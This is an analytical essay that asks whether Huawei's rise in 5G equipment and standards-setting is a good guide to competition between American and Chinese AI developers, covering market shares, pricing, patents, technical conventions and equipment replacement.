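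Credit is the hardest part to value. Huawei told Yap that its customers had seldom used more than 10 per cent of a $30 billion credit line from China Development Bank. But Huawei's deputy chairman said in 2011 that the bank had lent those customers $10 billion since 2004. Both statements could be true if the first describes loans outstanding at any one time. Even unused credit can help a seller. Fred Hochberg, a former head of the US Export-Import Bank, compared Huawei to a house buyer who arrives with half a million dollars of credit already arranged.

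Some of the government's help to Huawei was not financial. In the late 1990s, when anonymous accusations of tax evasion were hurting Huawei's business, the mayor of Shenzhen appealed to a vice-premier, who sent a team of auditors. They cleared the company within weeks.

Huawei also objected that the $75 billion estimate ignored thirty years of research, according to SHINE's *Huawei dismisses WSJ report of state aid*. By its own accounts, it spent more than 480 billion yuan on research in the ten years to 2018, or a little over $70 billion. But China gives tax deductions to companies that do research, so the money Huawei saved this way belongs in both the research and subsidy totals.

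*How China's Mercantilist Policies Have Undermined Global Innovation* (2020), by ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues that without unfair state policies neither Huawei nor ZTE would have more than a trivial share of the market, even in China. ITIF may well be right that Huawei could not have grown so large without the state. But ZTE, which is only two years older, shared the reported quotas and could also borrow from state banks. It never came close to Huawei's size, and in 2025 it was the world's fourth-largest RAN vendor and the fifth-largest outside China. American sanctions on ZTE explain part of the difference, though Huawei was already far ahead when they began.

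State support was probably necessary for Huawei's rise, but ZTE's record suggests that it was not sufficient. *How Huawei Weathered the Storm*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, similarly attributes Huawei's later survival of American sanctions to its research and range of businesses as well as state money.

Huawei's rivals also made mistakes. Wang Jianzhou, who ran two of China's state-owned operators in the 2000s, dealt with Lucent, Nortel, Alcatel, Motorola and Siemens as they declined. Light Reading reports that Wang blamed their decline on chasing short-term profit, neglecting long-term investment, buying businesses they did not need and then selling important assets to stop the losses. Wang was one of Huawei's biggest customers, so he is not a neutral source, but Lucent did cut its research spending by three-quarters within a few years.

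### Testing the first-mover lesson

Huawei overtook all four early leaders that Smith named in his written testimony, so the first company to develop and sell a technology is not always hard to displace.

Smith more likely meant the first company to sell widely in a particular country. In Axios's (2025) report of the testimony, the remark came just after a sentence about whose technology the rest of the world would adopt. Some evidence supports this reading. Huawei was the largest supplier of certain network equipment in Kenya by 1998, and the research firm Omdia still ranked it first in the Middle East and Africa in 2025. Omdia's lists in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Omdia* (2025) and TelecomTV also show that each region's three largest vendors were the same in 2025 as in 2024.

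A long-held lead does not prove that arriving early caused it. Huawei's prices in Africa were low in 1998 and stayed low, so an operator that chose afresh every few years might have picked Huawei each time. The places where Huawei arrived late are a better test. In Europe, Vodafone and Telefónica already had suppliers and bought from Huawei anyway. Established vendors also still lose large customers. Ericsson gained market share in 2024 thanks to a contract with AT&T, and Nokia lost share in the United States as a result.

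Huawei's history suggests that vendors' market positions change slowly while operators are running the equipment they have, and faster when a new generation gives operators a reason to buy again. A late entrant can then overtake the leaders if its products are good enough and it can afford to undercut them on price. Huawei became known internationally during the move from 2G to 3G, and took about half of the market in 4G.

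In May 2025 this was mainly a warning to American AI companies, which were in a similar position to Lucent in 1999. If the pattern held, selling early would protect them only until their customers next had a reason to choose, which with AI models can happen within months. Smith's advice to export quickly doesn't follow from how Huawei overtook its rivals, but it may still have been good, since a company that sells nothing in a country has no customers there to keep.

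### Five vendors share the equipment market

Few companies are left that could repeat what Huawei did. Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung, in that order, took 96 per cent of the world's RAN revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Dell'Oro Group (2026). Omdia's figure for the first quarter was slightly lower, at about 94 per cent, according to RCR Wireless News' *Emerging markets drove global RAN growth in Q1, Omdia says* (2026). Huawei and Ericsson alone had nearly two-thirds of the market in the first nine months of 2025, a Dell'Oro analyst told Fierce Network (*Huawei, Ericsson secure nearly two-thirds of the RAN market share*).

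The market has also become more concentrated. According to TelecomLead's *Global RAN Market Stabilizes in 2025*, the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index for RAN reached its highest level in ten years in 2025. The index measures concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A new vendor would have to spend years developing radios and software, and persuade operators that its equipment was reliable, to enter a market that has stopped growing.

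Huawei's lead in this market depends on China. Huawei had 31.3 per cent of world RAN revenue in 2023 and gained share in each of the next two years. Outside China, however, Ericsson was the largest vendor in 2025, with 37 per cent, according to TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026). Huawei overtook Nokia that year to become second. Rhodium Group calculates that Huawei and ZTE have made roughly half of 5G RAN sales outside China and the G7 since 2018.

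Figures for all telecom equipment, including routers and fibre-optic systems, are more favourable to Huawei, and people sometimes quote them as if they were for mobile networks. Huawei had 31 per cent of that larger market in the first half of 2025. Outside China, it still led with 21 per cent to Nokia's 17, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market*.

### Expensive to train, cheap to copy

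Many companies develop frontier AI models, while only a handful share the market for 5G network equipment, even though both are expensive to develop. Rhodium Group counts 45 notable models from the United States in 2025, 31 from China, and fewer than ten from any other country.

Much of the difference comes from how easily AI models can be copied. Huawei has to manufacture every base station it sells, whereas another company can adapt an open-weight model without paying for the original training. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. American companies accuse several Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that the practice was serious but could not fully explain China's progress, because Chinese researchers had also published advances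 of their own.

Many of those advances make models cheaper to run. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word), which greatly reduces the computing it needs. Chinese developers have also found ways to store weights with less precision and to spend less computing on long documents. Chan attributes this effort largely to a shortage of chips and money.

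Huawei's low prices, unlike those of Chinese AI developers, came from orders reserved for it at home and the state credit it could offer foreign customers. Chinese AI developers are also free of some foreign competition at home, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell there, but they compete fiercely with one another. In May 2024 DeepSeek released a very cheap model, and within weeks Alibaba had cut the price of one of its own by 97 per cent. Such competition makes it hard for these companies to use profits from China to pay for discounts abroad.

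The American companies also have far more money to spend. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, Chan told the committee, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Huawei caught up with Lucent while Lucent was cutting its research. Anyone who expected Chinese AI companies to overtake American ones in the same way had to explain how they would do it against rivals spending several times as much.

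### Downloads, traffic and revenue

The most impressive numbers for Chinese models come from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download models. Chinese models had more than 2 billion downloads there in 2025, or 41 per cent of the total, according to Rhodium Group. American models had about 1.6 billion, or 31 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for more than 1.4 billion, and DeepSeek was second among Chinese developers with 484 million. Without Qwen, China would have been far behind the United States, so the national figure largely reflects Alibaba's success.

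Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A company's servers may download the same file every time they restart, which can add thousands of downloads but no users. Another company may download a model once and use it to serve millions of people. Small models tend to be downloaded most because they run on ordinary computers and developers use them for tests. The count excludes the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic because nobody can download them. The 41 per cent is therefore a share of downloads of models that companies give away, and most of the leading American companies' business does not come from such models.

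Routing services come closer to measuring use. They let a developer send requests to hundreds of models through one account and count the tokens each model handles. OpenRouter, a popular routing service, reported that Chinese open-weight models handled as little as 1.2 per cent of its weekly traffic in late 2024 and almost 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025, with an average of about 13 per cent over a year. But people who sign up for such a service want to compare models and prices, so they are probably more willing than most to try a cheap one. OpenRouter's figures also exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or run Qwen on their own machines.

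According to Chan, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen because the model is fast, capable and inexpensive. Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, began sending its engineers' requests to Chinese open-weight models by default. Its AI spending fell by nearly half even as its engineers used far more tokens, according to Rhodium Group. However, Coinbase made five changes at once, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from the Chinese models.

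The comparison is very different when measured by revenue. Zhipu, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, is one of the few Chinese model developers to publish its accounts. Its 2024 revenue was 312 million yuan (about $43 million), mostly from installing models on customers' own computers. OpenAI's revenue that year was more than eighty times as large. Both companies have grown quickly since, but in April 2026 Chan still described American companies as far more successful at earning money from the use of their models.

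A developer that gives away its model's weights will find it hard to charge for anything else. In January 2025 Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 to their cloud customers within days of its release. Companies that used R1 there paid Microsoft or Amazon, and the licence did not require anyone to pay DeepSeek. Huawei, by contrast, was still paid for every base station when a Chinese bank financed an operator's new network, and the operator owed the money to the bank.

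The work that businesses will pay most for also tends to need the best models. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has argued that consumer products can often do without them, but that business customers gain more from greater intelligence. Chinese developers therefore earn little from easy tasks, where their models are good enough, and have trouble winning work on hard ones. Some developers have started to require large commercial users to negotiate a separate licence. This may help fund further training, but it also gives those users less reason to choose their models.

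### What one task costs

Suppose a phone company wants a model to read 10,000 customer complaints and draft replies. Each complaint, with the company's instructions, takes 2,000 tokens, and each reply takes 500. The model reads 20 million tokens and writes 5 million.

In May 2025 DeepSeek's standard price for V3 was $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens. Anthropic charged $3 and $15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the leading closed models.

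| Model | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | $5.40 | $5.50 | $10.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $60.00 | $75.00 | $135.00 |

V3 is 92 per cent cheaper, three times Huawei's usual discount. Rhodium Group reports that companies can save up to 90 per cent by giving simple, high-volume tasks to Chinese models.

The saving is only $124, though, or just over a cent per complaint. If a bad reply costs the company $2 of an employee's time to correct, the saving disappears once V3 writes about 62 more bad replies than Claude out of 10,000, a difference of about 0.6 per cent. If the company only wanted to sort the complaints by subject, a mistake would cost it almost nothing and V3 would be the obvious choice. If it wanted to change its billing software, one serious mistake could cost more than the whole job on either model.

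The calculation assumes that both models use the same number of tokens. Some models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too, so a lower price per token can still mean a higher bill. The phone company could also download V3 and run it on rented chips, but for a single batch, paying an engineer to set it up would cost more than using either model. That option makes more sense for a company that receives complaints all day or cannot send its customers' data to China.

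### Did cheap Chinese products spread quickly?

A forecaster who relied on Huawei's history in May 2025 would have expected cheap, good-enough Chinese AI to spread quickly. This was right for open-weight models, but it was easy to predict because DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart that January and Qwen already had a large following among developers.

The Huawei precedent was less helpful for forecasting how fast Chinese AI models would spread. After its first decade abroad, Huawei had a tenth of the world market. Alibaba published the first Qwen weights in August 2023, and in 2025 Qwen models accounted for more than a quarter of all downloads on Hugging Face. Downloads are very different from sales, but no equipment maker could have reached so many users in two years, whatever it charged, because operators have to buy and install each base station.

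Huawei's history would also have led the forecaster to look for the early customers of Chinese AI models in poor countries. Developers there use these models, but so do Airbnb and Coinbase, which could easily afford American ones. The two companies cared about price because they had a very large number of simple requests. A hospital in Kenya with a few difficult cases a day might have more reason than Airbnb to pay for the best model.

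The forecast has been much less accurate for Chinese AI hardware. Rhodium Group finds that Chinese cloud companies have had almost no part in the global market for AI computing so far, although Chan notes that they are expanding in emerging markets. Huawei's attempts to export small numbers of AI chips have had little success, partly because of American pressure on the buyers. Limited supply is a simpler obstacle. Huawei could make as many base stations as its customers ordered, but Chinese manufacturers cannot yet make enough AI chips for China, so low prices abroad would mostly bring orders they could not fill.

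## The 5G standard and the standards AI uses

Huawei also helped write the specifications that its rivals' 5G equipment has to meet, and this worried American politicians almost as much as its sales did. ITIF (2021) described growing alarm about Chinese "domination" of standards bodies and quoted Senator Mark Warner's fear that "China is setting the standards for the future". People who apply the Huawei precedent to AI often expect the country whose technology spreads furthest to write the rules for everyone else.

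### How companies agree on a phone network

A Samsung phone has to work with an Ericsson base station at home and with a Huawei one when its owner travels. To communicate, the phone and the base station have to divide up time and radio frequencies in the same way, turn data into radio signals by the same method, and exchange the same messages to start a call. In the 2G and 3G years, many American operators used a different family of standards from European operators, so their customers' phones often did not work in Europe. Since 4G, almost every operator has used 3GPP's specifications.

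3GPP had 857 member organisations in 2024, most of them companies. According to *3GPP Newcomers "quick-start" guide* (Jain, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024), a new feature starts with a written proposal, and at least four companies must commit to working on it. Their engineers agree what the feature should do, then how the parts of the network will share the job, and finally the exact messages those parts will exchange. Sixteen working groups handle the technical detail, and three larger groups meet every quarter to approve the results.

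Each group tries to reach consensus, which in practice means no company keeps objecting. If the group can't reach consensus, the chair can call a vote, and the rules of 3GPP (2025) require 71 per cent of the votes cast for a proposal to pass. Companies with 30 per cent of the votes can therefore block a proposal but need many allies to pass one. A corporate group can cast at most 16 votes, however many subsidiaries it has.

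3GPP finishes a numbered release every 15 to 24 months. Each release is a fixed set of features that vendors can start to build. According to *6G* (2024), 3G spans five releases, 4G seven and 5G six. 3GPP tries to make each release work with older phones and equipment, so early decisions tend to last.

Any member can submit a proposal, but few can afford to send experts to every meeting. Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Qualcomm, Samsung and ZTE are about 1 per cent of the members, but they wrote 54 per cent of all contributions between 2016 and October 2023, according to PYMNTS (2024).

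### Choosing an error-correcting code

Interference changes some of the ones and zeros in a radio signal. An error-correcting code adds extra bits that let the receiver find and correct the errors. To send 1011, for example, a phone can add three check bits, setting each so that a particular group of bits contains an even number of ones.

| Group | Data bits in the group | Their values | Check bit |
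|---|---|---|---|
| A | First, second, fourth | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| B | First, third, fourth | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| C | Second, third, fourth | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

The phone sends 1011010. If interference flips the third bit, the base station finds an odd number of ones in groups B and C and an even number in group A. Only the third bit belongs to both B and C but not to A, so the base station changes it back. The phone has to send seven bits to deliver four. A better code repairs more errors with fewer extra bits, but the receiver's chip also has to decode it quickly without draining the battery.

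Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes work like this example, but on thousands of bits, with each check covering only a few of them. Robert Gallager devised the codes at MIT in the early 1960s. A chip can run many of the checks at once, so LDPC codes suit fast downloads.

Erdal Arıkan, a professor in Turkey and former student of Gallager, invented polar codes and published them in 2008. They combine bits in a way that makes some positions very reliable and others almost useless. The sender puts its data in the reliable positions and fills the rest with values the receiver already knows. The receiver has to recover the bits largely one after another, which is slow for long messages, but polar codes perform very well on short ones.

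Huawei had researched polar codes for years and wanted 3GPP to use them in 5G. Qualcomm led the companies that favoured LDPC, including Samsung, Nokia, Intel and Verizon. Ericsson, LG and Orange wanted to combine LDPC with turbo codes, which 3G and 4G already used. Their joint presentation with AccelerComm, *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), called polar codes "not mature" and warned that the more accurate way of decoding them would be slower and use more energy. AccelerComm, a British company promoting turbo codes, had a commercial reason to criticise polar codes, but no company had yet sold a product that used them.

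3GPP's radio group chose 5G's error-correcting codes over three meetings in 2016. In Lisbon in October, it chose LDPC for long blocks of user data, such as video. In Reno in November, it chose LDPC for short blocks as well, and polar codes for the control channel, which carries the short instructions that tell a phone when and on which frequencies to send and receive. Signals Research Group's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), written by analysts who attended the Reno meeting, called the result "an agreement of sorts".

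Qualcomm's side therefore got nearly all the traffic, while Huawei's side got a small part that every 5G phone needs. The decision did not keep anyone else from using polar codes. By June 2017, Qualcomm had built both codes into its 5G prototype (Qualcomm, 2017).

### Why people called it a Chinese victory

Days after the Reno meeting, Caixin Global's *China Finds Place at Global Tech Table with 5G Win* (2016) presented the choice of polar codes as a major advance for Beijing. China had promoted its own versions of 3G and 4G, partly to reduce what its companies paid for foreign patents. With 5G, a technology that Chinese companies supported became a core part of the global standard. The article's headline did not mention LDPC, and neither did many later accounts.

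The companies had not divided neatly by nationality. At the August meeting in Gothenburg, ZTE, Xiaomi and Oppo supported LDPC for user data, while Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone supported polar codes. By the Lisbon meeting, most Chinese manufacturers wanted a mixture of the two. According to TechNode (2018), only Huawei voted for polar codes alone at that meeting, and Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, voted for LDPC alone. Lenovo later voted for polar codes in Reno.

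Hardly anyone in China objected until May 2018, when a post about Lenovo's vote spread online. The United States had just cut ZTE off from American components, and people accused Lenovo of betraying its country. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, denied this in an open letter. Caixin Global's *Patriotic Storm Trips Up Lenovo* (2018) reports that Liu said the company had considered both its own interests and those of national industry. Liu also said that he and Huawei's founder agreed Chinese companies should be united.

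ITIF mentions accusations that Chinese representatives vote as a bloc. The 2016 votes are good evidence that they didn't always do so. But after 2018, a Chinese company that preferred an American proposal had reason to fear the reaction at home, so the earlier votes are weak evidence of how independently Chinese companies vote now.

The companies studying 6G took LDPC and polar codes as their starting point, according to 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026). RCR Wireless (2026) reports that they agreed early to keep proven 5G technologies where they could. Phones sold in the 2030s will probably still use the codes that companies chose in 2016.

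### What Huawei's patents earn

A company that helps write a 3GPP standard generally promises to license its standard-essential patents on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. This means Huawei cannot keep polar codes for itself or charge Ericsson more than it charges a similar customer. The promise doesn't set a price, so companies negotiate one and sometimes ask a court to decide.

Patent owners declare which of their patents might be essential, often before 3GPP has finished the specification, and nobody checks the list. An owner that fails to declare a patent may have trouble enforcing it later, while declaring one that turns out to be irrelevant has little downside. Experts who compare declared patents with the final specification usually find that fewer than half are essential.

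By late 2018 Huawei had declared 1,529 5G patents and Nokia 1,397, according to CNAS, which warned against treating such counts as proof of leadership. In early 2021 the research firm IPlytics ranked Huawei first, with about 15 per cent of declared patent families (a family is the set of patents that protects one invention in different countries). When IPlytics counted only families with a patent granted in the United States or Europe, Huawei had about 14 per cent and fell slightly behind Nokia, Samsung and Qualcomm. Analysts who tried to identify which patents were actually essential to the standard put Huawei's share between under a tenth and almost a fifth, and disagreed on who was first.

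MLex (2026) reports that a newer analysis by LexisNexis connects patents to the working groups that wrote each part of the standard. It found that Huawei's patents were well represented in the mandatory core of 5G, including the radio signal. This analysis is more informative than a simple count but still relies on declarations.

If a court valued all the 5G patents in a $500 phone at $20 and divided the money by each owner's share, Huawei would get $3.00 with a 15 per cent share and $2.80 with 14 per cent. It would get $1.60 if its true share were 8 per cent and $3.80 if it were 19 per cent. Huawei's published maximum is $2.50 per phone, which the table compares with the maximums of three rivals.

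| Owner | Published maximum | Cost for a $500 phone |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm | 3.25% of the price, up to a price of $400 | $13.00 |
| Ericsson | $5 | $5.00 |
| Nokia | €3 | About $3.50 |
| Huawei | $2.50 | $2.50 |

Huawei would collect about a tenth of these four companies' $24, or half a per cent of the phone's price. Most phone makers pay less than the published rates, and those with patents of their own often trade licences instead of paying in full.

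If Huawei collected $2.50 on each of the roughly 1.2 billion smartphones sold in a year, it would receive $3 billion. Its actual licensing revenue from all its patents in 2022 was about $560 million, or 0.6 per cent of its sales. Qualcomm's licensing business took in more than ten times as much that year. Huawei's patents can also deter rivals from suing it, because it could countersue, and the revenue figures don't include that benefit.

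### Seats and influence

Influence over a standard is harder to measure than licence fees, because the leading company depends on the measure used. A study by the research firm Strategy Analytics, summarised in EU Reporter (2020), found that Huawei submitted the most contributions to 5G standards, Ericsson's staff held the most chair positions, and 3GPP accepted a higher proportion of papers from Nokia than from any other company.

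Chairs have power because they judge whether a group has reached consensus and decide whether to call a vote. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports that Chinese organisations' share of 3GPP's chairs and vice-chairs rose from 17 per cent in 2012 to 36 per cent in 2021. But Baron and Kanevskaia, in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, found that Chinese people's share of working-group chairs was well below their share of attendance, both at 3GPP and at two bodies that write internet and Wi-Fi standards. Both findings can be true because SESEC also counts vice-chairs and classifies people by their employer's nationality rather than their own.

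Baron and Kanevskaia found that Huawei had become the first company to send the most people to all three bodies. It had also hired far more engineers with experience of standards work than any other company, and such experience was the best predictor of who would later become a chair. 3GPP's current rules limit what a country can gain this way. A working group elects up to three leaders, and normally no more than two can come from companies in the same national or regional standards organisation.

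This work gave Huawei an early understanding of each new feature and a say in which ones 3GPP adopted. But Huawei could not impose a design that others rejected, and its proposal for new internet protocols at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, never became a standard. The 5G standard included Huawei's ideas, but this did not oblige anyone to buy from Huawei, because Ericsson and Nokia built equipment to the same specification.

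### Conventions that AI companies copied

AI models don't need a common specification to be useful. Alibaba can redesign Qwen without asking Google, because Qwen models don't have to decode signals from Google's models. People and programs use both through ordinary text, and a company unhappy with one model can try another without replacing its customers' phones.

Common conventions help when one company's product has to work with another's, such as when software runs on a chip or an application calls a model. Usually one company published something useful and others copied it. AI companies didn't set up a body like 3GPP to agree on these conventions.

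CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, lets programmers use Nvidia's graphics chips for calculations other than graphics. McMahon explains in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* that Nvidia gave the software away, helped scientists adapt their programs to it, and added libraries of ready-made code for AI. It kept the source code closed, and CUDA runs only on Nvidia's chips.

CUDA is the AI convention that has earned its owner the most money. Nvidia doesn't charge for it, but a developer whose software depends on it has to buy or rent Nvidia's chips, or pay to rewrite the software. Huawei had to promise to license its essential patents to rivals on fair terms, but Nvidia never made that promise for CUDA. A phone maker could license all of Huawei's 5G patents, including those on polar codes, for at most $2.50 per phone. Developers can't pay a similar fee to run CUDA on Huawei's chips.

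Huawei has written its own equivalent of CUDA, called CANN, and said in August 2025 that it would publish the source code. It has also tried to get around CUDA through software that Nvidia doesn't control. Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, a free tool that Meta created and handed to a foundation in 2022. Huawei joined the foundation's board in October 2023, after the leading members, including Nvidia, unanimously approved it. Huawei has built an adapter that runs PyTorch programs on its chips, but PyTorch's developers test new features on Nvidia's chips first. Chinese programmers complained to one another in 2024 and 2025 that Huawei's version was unreliable. Huawei also supports ONNX, an open file format from Meta and Microsoft that helps developers move a trained model between different kinds of chip.

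Applications usually send requests to models in a format that OpenAI designed. Each request contains the model's name, the messages so far (labelled by author), and settings such as the maximum length of the reply. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot accept requests in this format, as does the most popular free software for running open-weight models. DeepSeek tells developers to use OpenAI's software library and change the web address, the access key and the model's name.

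OpenAI controls its own version and introduced a newer one in March 2025, but it has not stopped rivals from copying the format. A lawsuit might fail, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Google's copying of about 11,500 lines of the Java programming language's interface for Android was fair use. OpenAI earns nothing when a developer uses its format to call Qwen, and the format makes it easier for OpenAI's customers to leave.

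The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does a similar job for the tools that models use, such as calendars, databases and search engines. Without a common protocol, connecting 5 AI assistants to 20 tools could take 100 separate connectors. If they all support MCP, it takes 25, one for each assistant and each tool. Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024, and anyone can adopt it without paying. OpenAI and Google announced support for it the following spring, as did the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu, although Anthropic does not sell its models in China. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, which looks after widely used free software.

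### Committees and governments

Formal standards bodies also work on AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, set up a joint AI committee in 2017. The committee held its first meeting in Beijing. Its first chair, Wael Diab, worked for Huawei, and the American national standards body runs its secretariat. Delegations represent national standards bodies, so a company cannot submit a proposal in its own name as it can at 3GPP.

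The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its use of AI, including who is responsible, how to assess risks and what records to keep. A company can hire an auditor to certify that it follows the standard. The standard does not specify how a model works, and two models can exchange text without following it. A Chinese or American committee chair can still influence how auditors judge AI companies, but that is much less influence than deciding how every 5G phone encodes its signals.

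The US standards agency, NIST, has published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, but some standards elsewhere have more force. Since September 2025, China has required companies that offer services there to follow a national standard for labelling AI-generated text, images and video. The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers models there, and European standards bodies are writing detailed standards to go with it. The EU has few frontier models of its own, but it can set conditions for American and Chinese developers because they want to sell to its 450 million people.

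China has also tried to shape international standards. A national strategy called China Standards 2035 encourages Chinese companies to lead work on AI and other new technologies, and people from Huawei have chaired ITU groups on AI, according to Baron and Kanevskaia. Rhodium Group says China often develops a technology at home, shows that it works, and then uses that success to shape global standards. It expects this approach to matter most for robots and factory equipment that use 6G. Because these machines will have to exchange signals with a network, the 5G precedent should fit them better than it fits chatbots.

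### DeepSeek's number format

In August 2025 DeepSeek released V3.1, a model that used a number format called UE8M0. The company said the format was "designed for the next generation of domestically produced chips". Sharma sees this as an attempt to use a popular model to guide the development of Chinese hardware, so that chipmakers build what the model needs and customers who already use the model buy the chips.

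The format saves memory by letting a group of numbers share one scale. To store 0.0029, 0.0049 and –0.0059, for example, a chip can keep 3, 5 and –6 with a shared scale of 1/1,024. UE8M0 allows only scales that are powers of two. Since 1/1,024 is 2 to the power of –10, the chip can record just the exponent, –10, which fits in eight bits. Scaling by a power of two is also simpler for a chip than ordinary multiplication.

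Chip designers already knew the format, though Sharma writes that almost no one had heard of it. AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm had published it in 2023 as part of an open specification, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips support it. DeepSeek chose this mostly American format and told Chinese chipmakers that its models would use it. Any company can build a chip for the format, and DeepSeek cannot charge for it. The same release also let developers call DeepSeek's model using Anthropic's API format.

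DeepSeek's influence on chipmakers may matter more than the format. When DeepSeek released its next major model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had the model running on their chips the same day. This took planning, and Sharma thinks such cooperation could produce something like CUDA. But engineers can still move a Chinese model to American chips in days, and Sharma thinks no model is a standard yet. Chinese manufacturers' limited output of AI chips is another obstacle to a Chinese equivalent of CUDA.

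### Did the leader in adoption write the rules?

| Convention | Who controls it | Can a rival adopt it free? |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA | Nvidia | Free to use, but only on Nvidia's chips |
| OpenAI-style interface | OpenAI controls its own version; others copy it | Yes |
| MCP | A foundation that Anthropic helped set up | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | National standards bodies, through ISO and the IEC | Yes, after buying the document |
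| UE8M0 | The companies that published the open specification | Yes |

A forecaster who relied on the 5G episode in May 2025 would have expected the country that led in adoption to write the world's technical rules for AI. American companies had the most widely used chips and closed models, and they also created the most widely used conventions. This fits the forecast, but CUDA, the OpenAI-style interface and MCP were all in use by then, so a forecaster could have got this right without knowing anything about Huawei.

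Chinese open-weight models are a better test of whether adoption brings control over standards, because their share of downloads overtook that of American models during 2025. Chinese companies made these models work with American conventions rather than drawing developers towards Chinese ones, so developers could adopt them without rewriting applications. The best counterexample so far is DeepSeek's choice of number format, which has mostly affected chipmakers in China.

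The forecast also gets the order of events in 5G wrong. Companies chose LDPC and polar codes in 2016, three years before the first commercial 5G networks and well before China had the largest one, so China's lead in using 5G came too late to affect that choice. Huawei's influence over 5G came from its research, its earlier sales, and the hundreds of engineers it sent to standards meetings.

The forecast was weakest on what companies would gain from writing the standards. Huawei's patents earned it less than 1 per cent of its revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic collect no fees from rivals that copy their conventions. CUDA has been far more valuable because Nvidia could keep competitors' chips from running it. 3GPP's licensing rules exist to prevent that kind of exclusion. For the forecast about Huawei to come true in AI standards, a Chinese company would need software like CUDA that developers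 everywhere depend on and that works properly only on Chinese chips. No Chinese company had that by December 2026.

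## Replacing Huawei equipment and replacing an AI model

An operator that drops Huawei has to send workers up towers to replace equipment, though its customers can keep their phones because a 5G phone works with any vendor's base station. A company that drops one AI model for another may only have to change a line of code. Whether early suppliers of AI would be as hard to replace as Smith expected depends on whether switching is more like replacing tower equipment or changing a line of code, and that differs between models, cloud services and chips.

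### Why operators keep the equipment they have

A base station has two main parts. The radio, near the antenna, sends and receives signals, and the baseband unit, often at the foot of the tower, turns them into data. The standards body 3GPP specifies how a base station communicates with phones, but each vendor connected its radios to its baseband units in its own way, so an operator normally had to buy both from the same company.

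Early 5G tied operators to their vendors in another way. In most of the first 5G networks, a phone connected to a 4G base station, which set up and controlled its link to the 5G radio. 3GPP specified how the 4G and 5G equipment should work together, but vendors implemented the specification differently enough that operators generally bought 5G radios from the vendor that had supplied the site's 4G equipment. Later 5G networks can work without 4G, but they need a new core, the central system that manages connections and routes traffic.

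Replacing Huawei equipment means visiting every site, often while the old network is still running. Contracts also last for years, during which the vendor often maintains the equipment and updates its software. AT&T's 2023 agreement with Ericsson, for example, could be worth $14 billion over five years.

Replacing equipment is unusually hard for Gogo, which provides internet access on business jets. It told the US telecom regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), that it could not run its old and new networks at the same time. It has to test the new software in flight, get aviation certification and update its customers' aircraft before switching the whole country over at once. In spring 2026 it was still waiting for a supplier to deliver the software.

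### The American removal programme

In March 2020 Congress created a programme, usually called "rip and replace", to reimburse small operators for removing, destroying and replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress appropriated $1.9 billion for it that December. The operators' approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion, an average of just under $40 million for each of 126 projects, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). When the FCC approved the applications in July 2022, it could offer each operator only 39.5 per cent of its costs.

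In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the $3.08 billion that its equipment replacement program still lacked. The FCC released the money in spring 2025 and gave most operators until 8 May 2026 to finish. It has since repaid the loan from a spectrum auction that raised $3.57 billion in winning bids (Krishnan, 2026, *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*). Auction proceeds normally go to the Treasury, so the public still bore the cost.

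By June 2026 operators had certified 53 of the 126 projects as complete, up from 13 in the FCC's December 2025 report, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The count therefore rose by 40 in six months, after more than five years in which operators finished few projects. The approaching deadline probably encouraged operators to file their paperwork, but the jump still suggests that Congress's failure to fund the work caused much of the delay, and that the six years since 2020 are a poor estimate of how long the work itself takes.

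It is still slow with full funding. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an order that extended some of the deadlines, describes what went wrong:

- Viaero, a rural operator based in Colorado, could not get enough antennas, tower crews or power distribution units. Data centres for AI had increased demand for the power units. A crew can't start on a site until every part has arrived, so one late part can delay work at several sites.
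- Nemont, a telephone cooperative, waited four months for cables and had to send back a truckload of equipment that was damaged on the way.
- Pine Telephone began installing a router and found that it did not work with its network.
- Northern Michigan University could not get steel for its last three towers.

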